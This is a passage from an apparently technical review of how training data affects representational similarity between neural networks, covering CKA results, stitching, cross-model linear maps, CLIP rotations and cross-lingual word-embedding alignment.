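In a second design, Li and colleagues varied how much the subject matter of two models' training data overlapped. Each model learned K classes, αK of which were the same for both. At α = 0, one CIFAR-100 classifier might be trained on beds and bicycles, and the other on bees and bottles. The language models used whole corpora instead of classes, with up to three per model, drawn from a list that included Shakespeare, simple stories, computer code and encyclopedia articles. Models that shared a class or corpus also shared the examples in it, so this design cannot separate the effect of shared subject matter from that of shared examples.

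Li and colleagues tested all the image models on the same two datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographed house numbers of SVHN, so this design can be compared with the first. None of the models had been trained on either dataset.

| Training data | Test inputs | Slope when models share examples | Slope when models share classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, classifier | MNIST | 0.07 | 0.29 |
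| CIFAR-100, classifier | SVHN | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| TinyImageNet, classifier | MNIST | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| TinyImageNet, classifier | SVHN | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder | MNIST | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder | SVHN | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Every slope is larger for shared classes. For CIFAR-100, learning different classes reduced similarity two to four times as much as learning the same classes from different images. The individual slopes are rough estimates because scores varied widely between pairs, especially on MNIST.

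Differences in training data barely affected the autoencoders. Even those trained on entirely different classes scored about 0.96 on MNIST. Reconstructing a picture of a ship requires much the same edges and colours as reconstructing one of a frog, whereas a classifier can discard whatever does not help it distinguish its own classes.

For language models that shared corpora, the slope was 0.42 on text from corpora that neither model had seen, much steeper than the 0.05 to 0.07 for models that shared passages of Shakespeare. However, the fitted line reaches 1.00 at full overlap, which would mean a perfect match between models that should still differ in their seeds. On corpora that only one of the two models had seen, the line passes 1, the highest possible score. A straight line evidently does not describe these results well, so the slope of 0.42 should not be taken literally.

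### Why less overlap sometimes gave a higher score

When Li and colleagues tested the CIFAR-100 classifiers on new images from the classes that both models had learned, CKA unexpectedly fell as the number of shared classes rose, with a slope of −0.11. For TinyImageNet, the slope was close to zero (0.01).

Li and colleagues looked for the reason with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. At α = 0.2, where CKA was about 0.745, the points extended from −50 to 50 along each axis. At α = 0.8, where CKA was about 0.665, they extended from −95 to 95. The researchers conclude that a greater variety of classes spreads the features out, which increases the absolute differences between the models and lowers CKA.

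This explanation cannot be right as it stands, because uniform rescaling has no effect on CKA. The t-SNE plots are also poor evidence of spread. The test images come only from shared classes, so there are four times as many at α = 0.8 as at α = 0.2. If t-SNE packed the points equally densely in both plots, the α = 0.8 plot would be twice as wide, which is close to the observed ratio of 1.9.

The number of classes in the test is a more likely cause. Suppose that each model learned 50 of the 100 classes, the most that would allow two models to have none in common. The test then covered 10 classes at α = 0.2 and 40 at α = 0.8. Suppose also that two networks agree perfectly about the C classes in the test, giving each class its own perpendicular direction of length 1, and that everything else in their representations is unrelated. Their score is then

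CKA = s / (s + v), where s = (C − 1)/C²

Here s is the contribution of the classes, and v is the fixed contribution of the unrelated variation. With v = 0.01, CKA is 0.90 for 10 classes and 0.71 for 40, although the networks' representations of the classes match equally well in both cases. CKA squares the variances, so the classes contribute less to the score when the same variance is divided among more directions.

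If v is set so that the formula gives the observed score of 0.745 for 10 classes, it predicts only 0.44 for 40 classes. The observed score for 40 classes was 0.665, so the extra overlap may have made the networks more alike. That would agree with the positive slopes on MNIST and SVHN, where the test inputs never changed. The formula could also explain why CIFAR-10 was not an exception. A CIFAR-10 model in this design could have at most five classes, so low overlap could leave a single class in the test, which makes s 0 and the score low. The calculation is only rough, because real networks do not give every class an equal and perpendicular direction. Testing the trained models again on a fixed set of shared classes would settle whether the extra overlap made them more alike.

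### The same images with other labels

Relabelling changes what a network has to learn without changing the input images. Bansal and colleagues replaced the ten CIFAR-10 classes with two categories, animals and objects. In other runs they kept the ten classes but gave 10%, 50% or all of the images a random label. They then stitched the lower layers of each network into a network trained on the ordinary labels.

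The first half of the layers worked as well as the ordinary network's own layers with two categories and with 10% or 50% random labels, but not with fully random labels. This makes sense given how much information the labels still contain. If half of the images are labelled at random from the ten classes, a picture of a cat still has the label "cat" about 55% of the time, against 5% for each of the other classes. If every label is random, the picture contains no information about the label, so the network can only memorise.

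A low penalty in the very first layers would prove little by itself, since Bansal and colleagues also got one from an untrained network. The network trained on fully random labels is therefore a valuable control. Its failure shows that the test can detect unsuitable layers within the first half of the network, and that the layers trained on coarse or partly random labels did not pass simply because any layers would.

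Bansal and colleagues also tested self-supervised networks, which learn a representation from images alone and use labels only to train a simple classifier added at the end. Networks trained on ImageNet with three such methods could be stitched to an ordinary supervised network at every layer, with at most about 5 percentage points of additional error. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, stitching added no more than 3 points, in the same range as for two supervised networks with different seeds. CKA between the self-supervised and supervised networks varied from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, and by that measure they differed more than two supervised networks with different seeds did.

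Li and colleagues built a dataset called ColorShapeDigit800K to study labels in isolation. Each image contains a geometric shape and a digit, and the images vary across 8 shapes, 10 digits and 10 colours. A label can name one, two or all three of these attributes. Both networks always train on identical images.

| Overlap level | Labels for the two networks | Number of classes | CKA on the fitted line |
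|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shape; digit | 8 and 10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Two attributes each, one of them shared | 80 and 80, or 80 and 100 | 0.33 |
| 3 | All three attributes for both | 800 and 800 | 0.65 |

The slope is 0.32 per level, or 0.64 on the scale of the other designs, where α runs from 0 to 1. This is the largest slope in the paper. CKA also rose on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN images, which the networks were not trained on, with slopes of 0.34, 0.20 and 0.40 on the same scale.

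The score at level 1 means that the two networks' representations of the same pictures were practically unrelated, even though one network identified the shape and the other the digit with over 99% accuracy. A linear map could therefore do little to predict one network's representations from the other's. If CKA were exactly zero, M, the matrix from which least squares builds its map, would contain only zeros, and the best linear map would predict the average for every picture. Each network apparently kept what its labels required and discarded the rest, as if the newspaper and medical models each had a single feature and had none in common.

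The rise from 0.01 to 0.65 should not be attributed entirely to shared labels, because the labels also become more detailed. A network that distinguishes 800 combinations must keep much more information than one that distinguishes 8 shapes. The design lacks a same-data baseline for the simple labels, such as two shape networks that differ only in their seed. Such a pair would probably score well, since both networks would sort the pictures into the same eight groups. If so, most of the gap at level 1 comes from the labels.

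This result doesn't necessarily contradict the tolerance for changed labels that Bansal and colleagues found. They found it in the first half of the network, whereas Li and colleagues looked only at the end, where a classifier has had the most opportunity to discard what it doesn't need. The labels were also related in different ways. Whether a picture shows an animal follows from its CIFAR-10 class, so learning the coarse labels is part of learning the full ones, whereas the shape next to a digit can't be inferred from the digit's name.

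### Comparing the effects

To compare the three designs, Li and colleagues computed the mutual information between the level of overlap and CKA, averaged over the architectures. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are unrelated. It was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared labels on the same images, and 0.747 for shared classes or corpora. They conclude that combining shared examples with shared tasks has the strongest effect.

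The figures do not support that conclusion, because mutual information measures how reliably one quantity indicates the other, not how much one changes with the other. Suppose CKA were exactly 0.970, 0.971 and 0.972 at three levels of overlap, with no variation between seeds. Each score would identify its level of overlap, so the mutual information would be as high as if the scores were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

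Mutual information also does not depend on the direction of a trend, so a score that reliably falls as overlap rises counts the same as one that reliably rises. The backward trend on CIFAR-100 therefore adds to the 0.747 that is supposed to show how strongly overlap makes models alike.

The three figures are also not directly comparable. The highest possible value depends on the number of overlap levels in the experiment, and ColorShapeDigit800K has only three. The ColorShapeDigit800K figure also comes from a single architecture on clean artificial images, while the other two average over classifiers, autoencoders and language models. Slopes are a better guide to the size of the effects, and by that measure labels matter most. This comparison is still rough, because the slope for labels comes from a different dataset.

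The version of the paper accepted at ICML in 2026, now called *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, makes more careful claims and covers a wider range of models, including large language models and image generators. According to its abstract, overlap in data and in tasks is positively associated with similarity in many settings. The evidence is clear for image and text classification but weaker for language generation. The abstract no longer claims that combining data and task overlap has the strongest effect. The weaker trend for language generation is another reason to discount the steep slope of 0.42 in the earlier version.

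The new version also reports results on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. These examples fooled a second vision model more often when its representations were more similar to those of the model they were made for. If training on overlapping data makes models more alike, it may also make them easier to attack in the same way. This is also an association, so a third factor such as accuracy could contribute to both the similarity and the shared vulnerability.

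### Joining models from separate institutions

Hospitals often cannot share their scans but can share networks trained on them. In *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) tested whether stitching could combine such networks. One pair of networks outlined the lower bowel in MRI scans of patients with cervical cancer, with 185 scans from a hospital in Leiden and 68 from one in Amsterdam. Another pair outlined polyps in endoscopy video frames from two public collections, one of 1,000 frames and one of 612.

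These datasets are for the same task, but they differ in more than their choice of examples. All the Amsterdam scans came from one model of 3-tesla scanner, while 164 of the 185 Leiden scans came from 1.5-tesla machines. The doctors who drew the reference outlines also worked at different hospitals. The datasets therefore differ more than two halves of CIFAR-10 do.

Guijt and colleagues inserted stitching layers in both directions between matching layers of the two networks. They trained each stitching layer to reproduce the other network's representation, rather than to perform the task, and measured the error after further layers had processed the output. Measuring the error later helps in networks with the common ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. If the correct value is −1 and the stitching layer produces −3, both become zero at the next step, so the mistake does not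 need correcting. At one chosen depth, the combined model then averaged each network's original representation with the one translated from the other network.

A network trained only on one hospital's data did about as well on that hospital's data as a network trained on both datasets, but notably worse on the other hospital's data. Averaging the final outputs of the two single-hospital networks improved on each network's performance on the other hospital's data, but reduced performance on its own hospital's data. Combining the networks with a well-placed pair of stitching layers kept the improvement and made performance on each network's own hospital's data competitive again.

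This suggests that a simple linear map can carry usable information between networks from different hospitals, because averaging good features with meaningless ones would probably make results worse. It does not measure how similar the networks are, and the comparison has no second network trained on the same hospital's scans as a same-data baseline. Two networks may also simply do better than one, and the stitching layers were fitted on data from only one of the two institutions.

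Averaging the weights of two networks is a stricter test of correspondence. Guijt and colleagues note that the averaged network often doesn't work, because the two networks often have their neurons in a different order. Git Re-Basin, a method from 2022, reorders the neurons before combining the weights, but it requires similar architectures, and reordering is not always enough. In a network that uses the tanh function, for instance, a neuron can also have the opposite sign. Stitching can handle both different architectures and differences that reordering doesn't fix, so it was more suitable for the two polyp networks, whose architectures differed.

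Measuring the effect of training data properly would take many more pairs of networks than any of these experiments compared, and each comparison normally requires running both networks on the same inputs. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, train another network to predict the similarity of two layers from the architecture and weights alone. They report that its predictions help to find corresponding layers and useful places for stitching in networks it was not trained on. New networks therefore don't have to be run on any inputs, but the predictor is trained on similarity scores measured on one fixed set of reference inputs. Its predictions still depend on that set, and two networks that are similar on the reference inputs could differ on others.

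### Losses by type of difference

The table lists the results that have a reasonable reference score. Its rows use different measures and test inputs, so the numbers should be compared only within a row. The CKA values come from the fitted lines.

| Difference between the two models | What stayed the same | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Different CIFAR-10 images | Architecture, source, labels | Almost no accuracy after stitching at any layer |
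| Different CIFAR-100 images | Architecture, classes, number of images | CKA of 0.45 instead of 0.57 |
| Different TinyImageNet images | Architecture, classes, number of images | CKA of 0.49 instead of 0.61 |
| Different passages of Shakespeare | Architecture, amount of text | CKA of 0.80 instead of 0.87 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for one, 10,000 for the other | Architecture, source, labels | Little accuracy in the first layers, much more in the middle |
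| Different CIFAR-100 classes | Architecture, number of classes | CKA of 0.41 instead of 0.70 on MNIST |
| Two categories instead of ten classes, or up to half of the labels random | Architecture, images | No accuracy in the first half of the layers |
| All labels random for one model | Architecture, images | Accuracy even in the first half of the layers |
| Shape labels for one, digit labels for the other | Architecture, images | CKA of 0.01, against 0.65 when both learn all three attributes |

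## Image models trained on different image collections

The controlled experiments used small networks, and most trained them on different parts of a single dataset. Large published models have been trained on different kinds of images, such as objects and scenes, or a broad set of faces and a more selective one. Comparing these models covers a much wider range of data differences, but the models usually also differ in other ways, such as architecture and training objective.

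### Objects and scenes

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014), which introduced stitching layers, included a comparison of this kind. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the lower layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on the object photographs of ImageNet, with those of three other networks. One was also trained on ImageNet, one on Places, a collection of scenes, and one on a mixture of the two. The architectures were similar but not identical. At each of five depths, they trained a linear stitching layer on ImageNet images and measured how often the stitched network's top prediction was wrong on new ones. AlexNet by itself was wrong 43% of the time.

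| Layers taken from the other network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| First three | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| First four | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| First five | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The ImageNet column is the same-data baseline. Compared with it, accuracy with the scene-trained network was the same at the first layer and 1, 4, 8 and 15 percentage points lower at the second to fifth. The first-layer result proves little, since Bansal and colleagues found a low penalty there even with an untrained network. The loss at the fifth layer is large, but the stitched network still classified 35% of images correctly among 1,000 classes, so the scene-trained network had kept a good deal of information about objects.

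Adding scenes to the training images caused a loss of only 2 points at the fifth layer (last column), so most of the 15-point loss must come from the absence of ImageNet's objects rather than the presence of scenes.

The Places network also learned different labels, the names of scenes. Li and colleagues later found that different labels can make the final representations of two networks almost unrelated even when the images are identical, so the labels may account for much of the loss in the deeper layers. All the tests also used objects. If the target had been a scene classifier, the ImageNet network might have fitted badly instead.

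### One rotation for images and text

CLIP and similar contrastive models learn from photographs and their captions, using one encoder for images and another for text. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) fitted a rotation between the image vectors of two such models, then applied the same rotation to their text vectors. This was not certain to work, because images and captions occupy separate regions of each model's latent space, and a map fitted in one region can easily be inaccurate in another.

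They tested three main pairs of models:

- OpenAI's CLIP and a CLIP of the same architecture trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web.
- A larger OpenAI CLIP and SigLIP, which has a different loss function as well as different data.
- The larger OpenAI CLIP and FLAVA, which also differs in more than its data.

On Oxford Pets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, the rotation raised the average cosine similarity between matching image vectors from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. It also greatly improved the match between text vectors, although Gupta and colleagues fitted it without any text. When they classified pictures by their nearest neighbours using translated vectors, the accuracy was about the same as the target model's.

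Roughly 800 to 1,200 pictures, covering 10 to 15 breeds, were enough to fit the rotation. That is about as many pictures as the vectors have dimensions. Adding more breeds hardly improved the rotation, even on breeds not used in the fit. The text vectors also needed a separate adjustment, subtracting the source model's average text vector and adding the target's. Without this step, classification accuracy changed little, but the cosine similarities fell considerably.

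One of the accuracy measures is much weaker evidence than it looks. It translates both the images and the class names from the source model, then checks which name is closest to each image. Rotations preserve dot products, so without the adjustment for averages, even a random rotation would reproduce the source model's accuracy exactly. The main evidence for the 10 to 15 breeds uses this measure, but the appendix reports the same pattern for stricter tests, such as comparing translated images with the target model's own text vectors.

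Gupta and colleagues also tried a general linear map and a small non-linear network. Both matched the image vectors more closely than the rotation did but gave lower accuracy when images had to be matched with text. This is what one would expect if the extra freedom lets a map fit the region where the images lie at the expense of the region where the captions lie. (The paper contradicts itself on the cosine similarity of text vectors, which is highest for the rotation according to the main text and for the flexible maps according to the appendix.)

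### Which differences in data the theory allows

The proof that accompanies these results begins, like Huh and colleagues' proof, with ideal models whose dot products equal the pointwise mutual information of an image and a text, apart from a constant. Gupta and colleagues then suppose that both training sets are filtered versions of one enormous collection, so that

p₁(x, y) ∝ u(x) v(y) p(x, y)

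where p(x, y) is the probability of image x with caption y in the full collection, and u(x) and v(y) are weights that describe how readily the first training set admits each image and each caption. Working through the probabilities, the filter changes the ideal dot product by

constant − log V(x) − log U(y)

where V(x) is the average of v over the captions that go with image x, and U(y) is the average of u over the images that go with caption y. If V is the same for every image and U is the same for every caption, the filter adds only a constant. Two models trained on differently filtered sets then have the same dot products between images and captions, apart from that constant.

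If the dot products match exactly, the rest of the argument resembles Roeder and colleagues' proof, with captions in place of output tokens. With enough captions, equal dot products imply that f′(x) = Af(x) for some matrix A. When both models have the same number of dimensions, the text vectors must satisfy g′(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y) to keep the dot products equal. CLIP-style models also scale every vector to length 1. If the images are varied enough, only a rotation preserves all these lengths, and for a rotation (Aᵀ)⁻¹ equals A, so the same matrix can map both image and text vectors.

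Discarding blurred photographs probably satisfies the condition on the filter, because captions seldom indicate whether a photograph is sharp. Discarding photographs of cars violates it, because U(y) is then much lower for captions about cars than for captions about dogs. The theorem therefore covers collections that differ in picture quality but not those that differ in subject.

It does not strictly cover LAION-400M either. That dataset excludes pairs whose image and caption OpenAI's CLIP rated as poorly matched. This filter depends on the image and caption together, so it cannot be written as u(x)v(y). Because the OpenAI model was used to filter the LAION model's training data, the two models were also not fully independent, which may explain some of the agreement between them.

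The appendix also includes an approximate same-data baseline, a rotation that Gupta and colleagues fitted between two OpenAI CLIP models with different architectures but probably the same training data. This rotation carried over from images to text consistently better than rotations between models trained on different data. One of those weaker pairs, OpenAI's CLIP and the LAION model, shared an architecture. For this pair, at least, the change of data and training run seems to have mattered more than a modest change of architecture.

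### Translation between many encoders

*Nature vs. Nurture*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, covers a wider range of image models and reaches less optimistic conclusions. It trains linear adapters that translate between every pair of models through a shared latent space, then tests the translated vectors on classification, retrieval and other benchmarks. It finds limits to how well vectors translate between models, and the pattern of success and failure resembles a family tree, with groups that reflect the models' architecture and training.

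This is compatible with what Gupta and colleagues found. Their models all learned by matching images with captions, so they would probably be on one branch of such a tree. Most of their tests also checked only for the right class, not for an accurate vector. The family tree does not show how much of the incompatibility comes from the images, because "training" also includes the objective and the labels.

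Translation between specialised encoders is also only partly successful. *MOSAIC* (2026) translates vectors for small patches of tissue between pathology encoders, using a shared space of 64 dimensions. The correct patch ranked first for 47% of translated vectors. The figure was 81% when vectors went into the shared space and back to the same encoder, so the narrow shared space accounts for some of the errors and differences between the encoders account for the rest. Translating into the Virchow encoder was consistently easier than translating into H-optimus-0.

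### Which properties recur across 162 models

None of these tests identifies the properties that the models share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for them in 162 image models. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories, through every model, and computed a table S of the similarity between each pair of photographs. They then approximated each table as

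S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a "dimension", which lists how strongly every photograph exhibits some property, such as showing food.

To compare two models, they matched the 50 dimensions of one with the 50 of the other, one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm. The universality of a dimension is its average agreement with its matches:

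universality = average over the other 161 models of cos²(w, w′)

Here w is the dimension and w′ is its match in the other model. The researchers also subtracted the agreement expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the photographs. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while independent runs on the same model had a median score of 0.84.

The most universal dimensions mostly corresponded to recognisable kinds of object. Volunteers recruited online looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on a dimension. They could find no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal.

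Mahner and colleagues conclude from several comparisons that training data do not explain universality. Six models trained on ImageNet-1K, the usual version with 1,000 classes, had about the same average universality as six models of similar architecture trained on the larger ImageNet-21K (standardised difference −0.18). But with so few models, this comparison does not rule out a large effect in either direction. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to 1.0.

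They also compared seven CLIP models that shared an architecture and an objective but were trained on different web collections. The universality scores of these seven varied less than those of seven models picked at random from the 162 (p = 0.009). This result would be expected even if data had a moderate effect, because models picked at random also differ in architecture and objective.

The effect was clearest in four additional models that differed only in their training images. The model trained on faces had a universality of 0.056, about half the 0.102 to 0.106 of the models trained on varied objects. Part of the gap may arise because the test photographs showed objects, and the face model was trained only on faces.

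These results are consistent with each other if the choice of collection matters little as long as the collection is broad. Most of the 162 models were trained on broad collections, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours models suited to tasks that people find useful. The sample therefore includes too few models trained on narrow collections to show much about the effect of narrow data.

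Another 25 networks in the sample, from the Taskonomy benchmark, learned different tasks from the same images. When the networks were grouped by type of task, each group's average universality was between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for all the models. The researchers attribute this to the narrowness of the tasks. But even the group that classified objects and scenes reached only about 0.12, so the shared image collection may be partly responsible.

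Universality also differs from the accuracy of a map. Suppose one model has a single dimension for animals and another has separate ones for mammals and birds. One-to-one matching gives the first dimension a poor score, although a linear map could predict it well by adding the other two. The average over 161 models also does not show which models agree. Two groups trained on different data could have equal universality scores even if each agreed mainly with its own members. The dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its similarity table as the universal ones, so a map that preserved only the universal dimensions would leave much of the variance unexplained.

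The prominence of object categories affects other similarity scores too. The CIFAR-10 classifiers' high CKA reflected shared categories more than agreement on individual images. *Dogs aren't Cars*, another workshop paper, finds that this problem arises whenever the test images span many categories. In its experiments, the models with the least capacity had the highest CKA scores.

Bosch and colleagues stress in their Umwelt hypothesis that people chose those categories. In line with this, Mahner and colleagues found that further training on human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine models.

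### Faces missing from the narrower collection

A generator turns a latent vector into an image, so people can check a map between two generators by eye. Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, fitted linear maps between face-generating models. One model, StyleGAN, was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-resolution photographs selected from the larger CelebA collection. Another, a variational autoencoder called SVAE, was trained on CelebA itself.

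The researchers generated faces with StyleGAN, encoded them with SVAE and fitted a linear map between the two sets of vectors. The faces SVAE produced from the translated vectors were close to those it produced from its own vectors, with a mean squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.116 between random CelebA photographs. For a map between two training runs of SVAE on the same data, the researchers instead measured the error against the original photographs. The error was 0.0035 without translation and 0.0067 with it. Because the two tests compare SVAE's output with different images, they do not show how much of the 0.014 error comes from the change of training data.

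StyleGAN generated all the faces used for the map to its latent space and back. Asperti and Tonelli also tested unusual CelebA faces, which they chose from the extremes of SVAE's latent space. StyleGAN could reproduce the general pose, colours and lighting of these faces, but not their details. Its error on them was 0.251, almost ten times the 0.026 on faces it had generated. Searching directly for a latent vector that would produce each face did not help.

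Asperti and Tonelli infer that StyleGAN's latent space corresponds to only part of SVAE's, because CelebA-HQ contains too few of some kinds of faces that SVAE can represent. If so, no map, however flexible, could translate those faces accurately, since StyleGAN has no vector for them. This error would not show up in a test that used only faces generated by StyleGAN.

The inference about the training data is plausible but unproven. StyleGAN was trained to generate images that a second network would classify as real, and models trained this way tend to omit rare kinds of image even when their data contain them. Training StyleGAN on all of CelebA would have shown whether the training data or the training method was responsible.

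### Whether one test set is enough

The CKA of two image models can change with the test images, but model pairs might still rank in a similar order on different datasets. To test this, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* measures the CKA of every pair of 64 models on each of 23 test datasets, then correlates the scores between every two datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

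Pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset therefore tend to be relatively similar on another. Clear exceptions included photographs of aircraft and two sets of medical images, where the scores agreed poorly with those on almost all the other datasets. The correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores, so it would still be 1 if every CKA score fell by half on a new dataset.

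Of the factors examined, the training objective influenced this consistency most. Similarities between self-supervised models carried over best from one dataset to another, and those between image-text models and supervised classifiers carried over worst. One proposed explanation is that captions and labels teach a model particular categories, so its representations generalise less well to images outside them.

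The size of the training set seemed to matter less, but this is hard to judge from the sample. Only image-text models were trained on the largest collections, and every model trained on ImageNet-21K was a supervised classifier, so an apparent effect of data could be an effect of the objective, or the reverse. All 64 models were also trained on large and varied collections. In a supplementary analysis, training on less varied images noticeably changed the consistency, much as training on faces lowered universality.

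### What else differed between the models

Architecture is another possible confounder, particularly when researchers compare intermediate layers. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) reports that transformers change their representations more smoothly from layer to layer than convolutional networks do. Layers at the same relative depth may therefore be at different stages of processing, which would lower their similarity score even if the models were trained on the same data.

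The table lists the differences that could have affected each comparison of image collections, along with the closest available baseline.

| Models compared | Differences besides the images | Closest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and Places classifiers | Labels; small differences in architecture | Another ImageNet classifier |
| OpenAI and LAION versions of CLIP | Captions; details of training | Two OpenAI models with different architectures and probably the same data |
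| OpenAI's CLIP and SigLIP or FLAVA | Captions, objective and architecture | The same two OpenAI models |
| ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K models | Number of classes and of images | None |
| Seven versions of CLIP | Captions; size of the collection | Random sets of seven models, which also differ in design |
| Four models trained on faces or other images | None reported | None |
| StyleGAN and SVAE | Architecture, objective and resolution | Two runs of SVAE on CelebA |

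Only the four models in the second-to-last comparison differed solely in their training images, and the available results for them measure universality, not map accuracy. Fitting maps between those models, and between two copies of each trained with different seeds, would fill that gap with fairly little compute.

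## Language models trained on different corpora, languages and fine-tuning data

Training data can differ more for text than for photographs, because two models can learn from languages that share almost no words. Researchers have fitted linear maps between languages since 2013, at first using word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that often appear near it. More recent work does the same with whole language models. Models that share their pretraining and differ only in fine-tuning are at the other extreme, because they start with the same coordinates.

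### Word embeddings trained on different text

When Moschella and colleagues compared FastText and Word2Vec through 300 anchors, they also ran two tests stricter than average cosine similarity. In one, they took a word's relative representation from one model and found its ten nearest neighbours in each model. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct ones, averaged 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other. That corresponds to roughly five or six shared neighbours out of ten. (The paper describes 0.34 as neighbourhoods matching exactly 34% of the time, which is not what the index measures.)

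The other test, retrieval, scores 1 if the word itself is the closest match in the other model, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The average was 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec and 0.98 in the other direction, so the right word came first at least 88% and 96% of the time, respectively. Without anchors, both scores were zero. Using very frequent words as anchors instead of random ones lowered the score from FastText to Word2Vec to 0.84, perhaps because frequent words cover less of the space.

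The two sets of vectors also differ in training method, and there is no same-data baseline, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference in neighbours comes from the training text.

*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) varied the text directly. It tested a method, published the same year by Conneau and colleagues, that finds a linear map between the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. The method learns a rough map through adversarial training, uses it to find pairs of words that are probably translations, and fits a rotation to those pairs with Procrustes. The last two steps can be repeated. The score is the share of 1,500 test words whose nearest vector in the other language belongs to a correct translation.

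For English and Spanish vectors trained on Wikipedia, the score was about 82%. Søgaard and colleagues then trained vectors on Wikipedia, proceedings of the European Parliament, and medical documents from the European Medicines Agency. They limited every corpus to 1.1 million sentences so that size could not explain the results. When both languages used Wikipedia, the smaller corpora reduced the score to 47%. English and Spanish also aligned well when both corpora were parliamentary or both were medical. When the two languages used different kinds of text, the score was close to zero.

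A second version of the experiment suggests that vectors from medical and parliamentary text do have something in common. Søgaard and colleagues replaced the adversarial step with a crude dictionary of words spelled the same in both languages, such as names, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Accuracy was reasonable in many of the mismatched cases, so a useful linear map existed there that the method without a dictionary had failed to find.

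Søgaard and colleagues also trained the Spanish vectors on the same text with CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours, instead of skip-gram, which predicts the neighbours from the word. Accuracy fell from 82% to zero. The CBOW vectors weren't defective, since they worked about as well as the skip-gram vectors for measuring similarity between Spanish words. Accuracy can therefore fall to zero without any change in the text, so a zero is a poor measure of how much two corpora differ.

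The same pattern appeared across languages:

| Language paired with English | Accuracy without a dictionary | Accuracy with identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

For Greek, Finnish and Estonian, about one in ten runs with a new random seed did as well as Turkish, which again points to an unreliable search. But the search doesn't explain everything, because Finnish and Estonian also scored lowest with identically spelled words.

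Søgaard and colleagues measured the difference in structure separately. They linked each word in a small sample to its nearest neighbours, did the same for the translations, and compared the eigenvalues λ of the two graphs' Laplacian matrices. (A Laplacian records which words are linked, and its eigenvalues do not depend on the order in which the words are listed.) The difference is

Δ = Σ(λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²

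summed over the largest eigenvalues, and identical graphs give zero. Spanish had a Δ of 2.1 with English, while the three languages on which the search failed had values of 5.0 to 7.3. Across eight language pairs, Δ and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.89 in strength. The neighbourhoods in the difficult languages really were arranged less like the English ones, and this may be what made the search fail.

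### Small corpora or different languages

Finnish Wikipedia is much smaller than Spanish Wikipedia, but Søgaard and colleagues concluded that this did not explain the difference in arrangement. When they tried a Finnish web corpus of 1.7 billion words, accuracy without a dictionary stayed at zero.

Two years later, the same three researchers came close to the opposite conclusion in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020). They attributed most of the variation between languages to how much text the vectors were trained on and for how long. Across languages, the accuracy of a map from English correlated at 0.72 with the size of the other language's Wikipedia.

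This correlation could arise because languages unlike English also tend to have small Wikipedias. To test this, Vulić and colleagues cut Spanish Wikipedia down to as little as 1.3 million tokens, about the size of the Amharic or Yoruba Wikipedia, and trained new vectors on what was left. Spanish vectors trained on one of these reduced corpora were as hard to align with English as those for Quechua, an unrelated language of the Andes.

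They also made other languages more comparable with Spanish. They chose Basque, Galician and Quechua because Wikipedia editors in the same regions might write about similar subjects, and they reduced words to their dictionary forms to remove most differences in inflection. With these controls, the gap in retrieval score between Spanish and Basque fell from 0.291 to 0.129. Spanish and Galician no longer differed noticeably, and neither did Bengali and Tamil.

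More than half of the gap between Spanish and Basque therefore came from factors other than the language itself. The remaining 0.129 could reflect Basque grammar or differences that the controls missed.

The two papers are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The later one fitted its rotations on dictionaries of 1,000 or 5,000 word pairs, so it measured how well a map could work, not whether an algorithm could find one unaided. More Finnish text could make a map work better without helping an unaided algorithm find it. The later paper has stronger controls, but it does not give a same-data baseline at each corpus size. Two sets of Spanish vectors trained on 1.3 million tokens each might also align badly with each other, in which case the problem would be noise rather than a difference from English.

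### Language models trained on different languages

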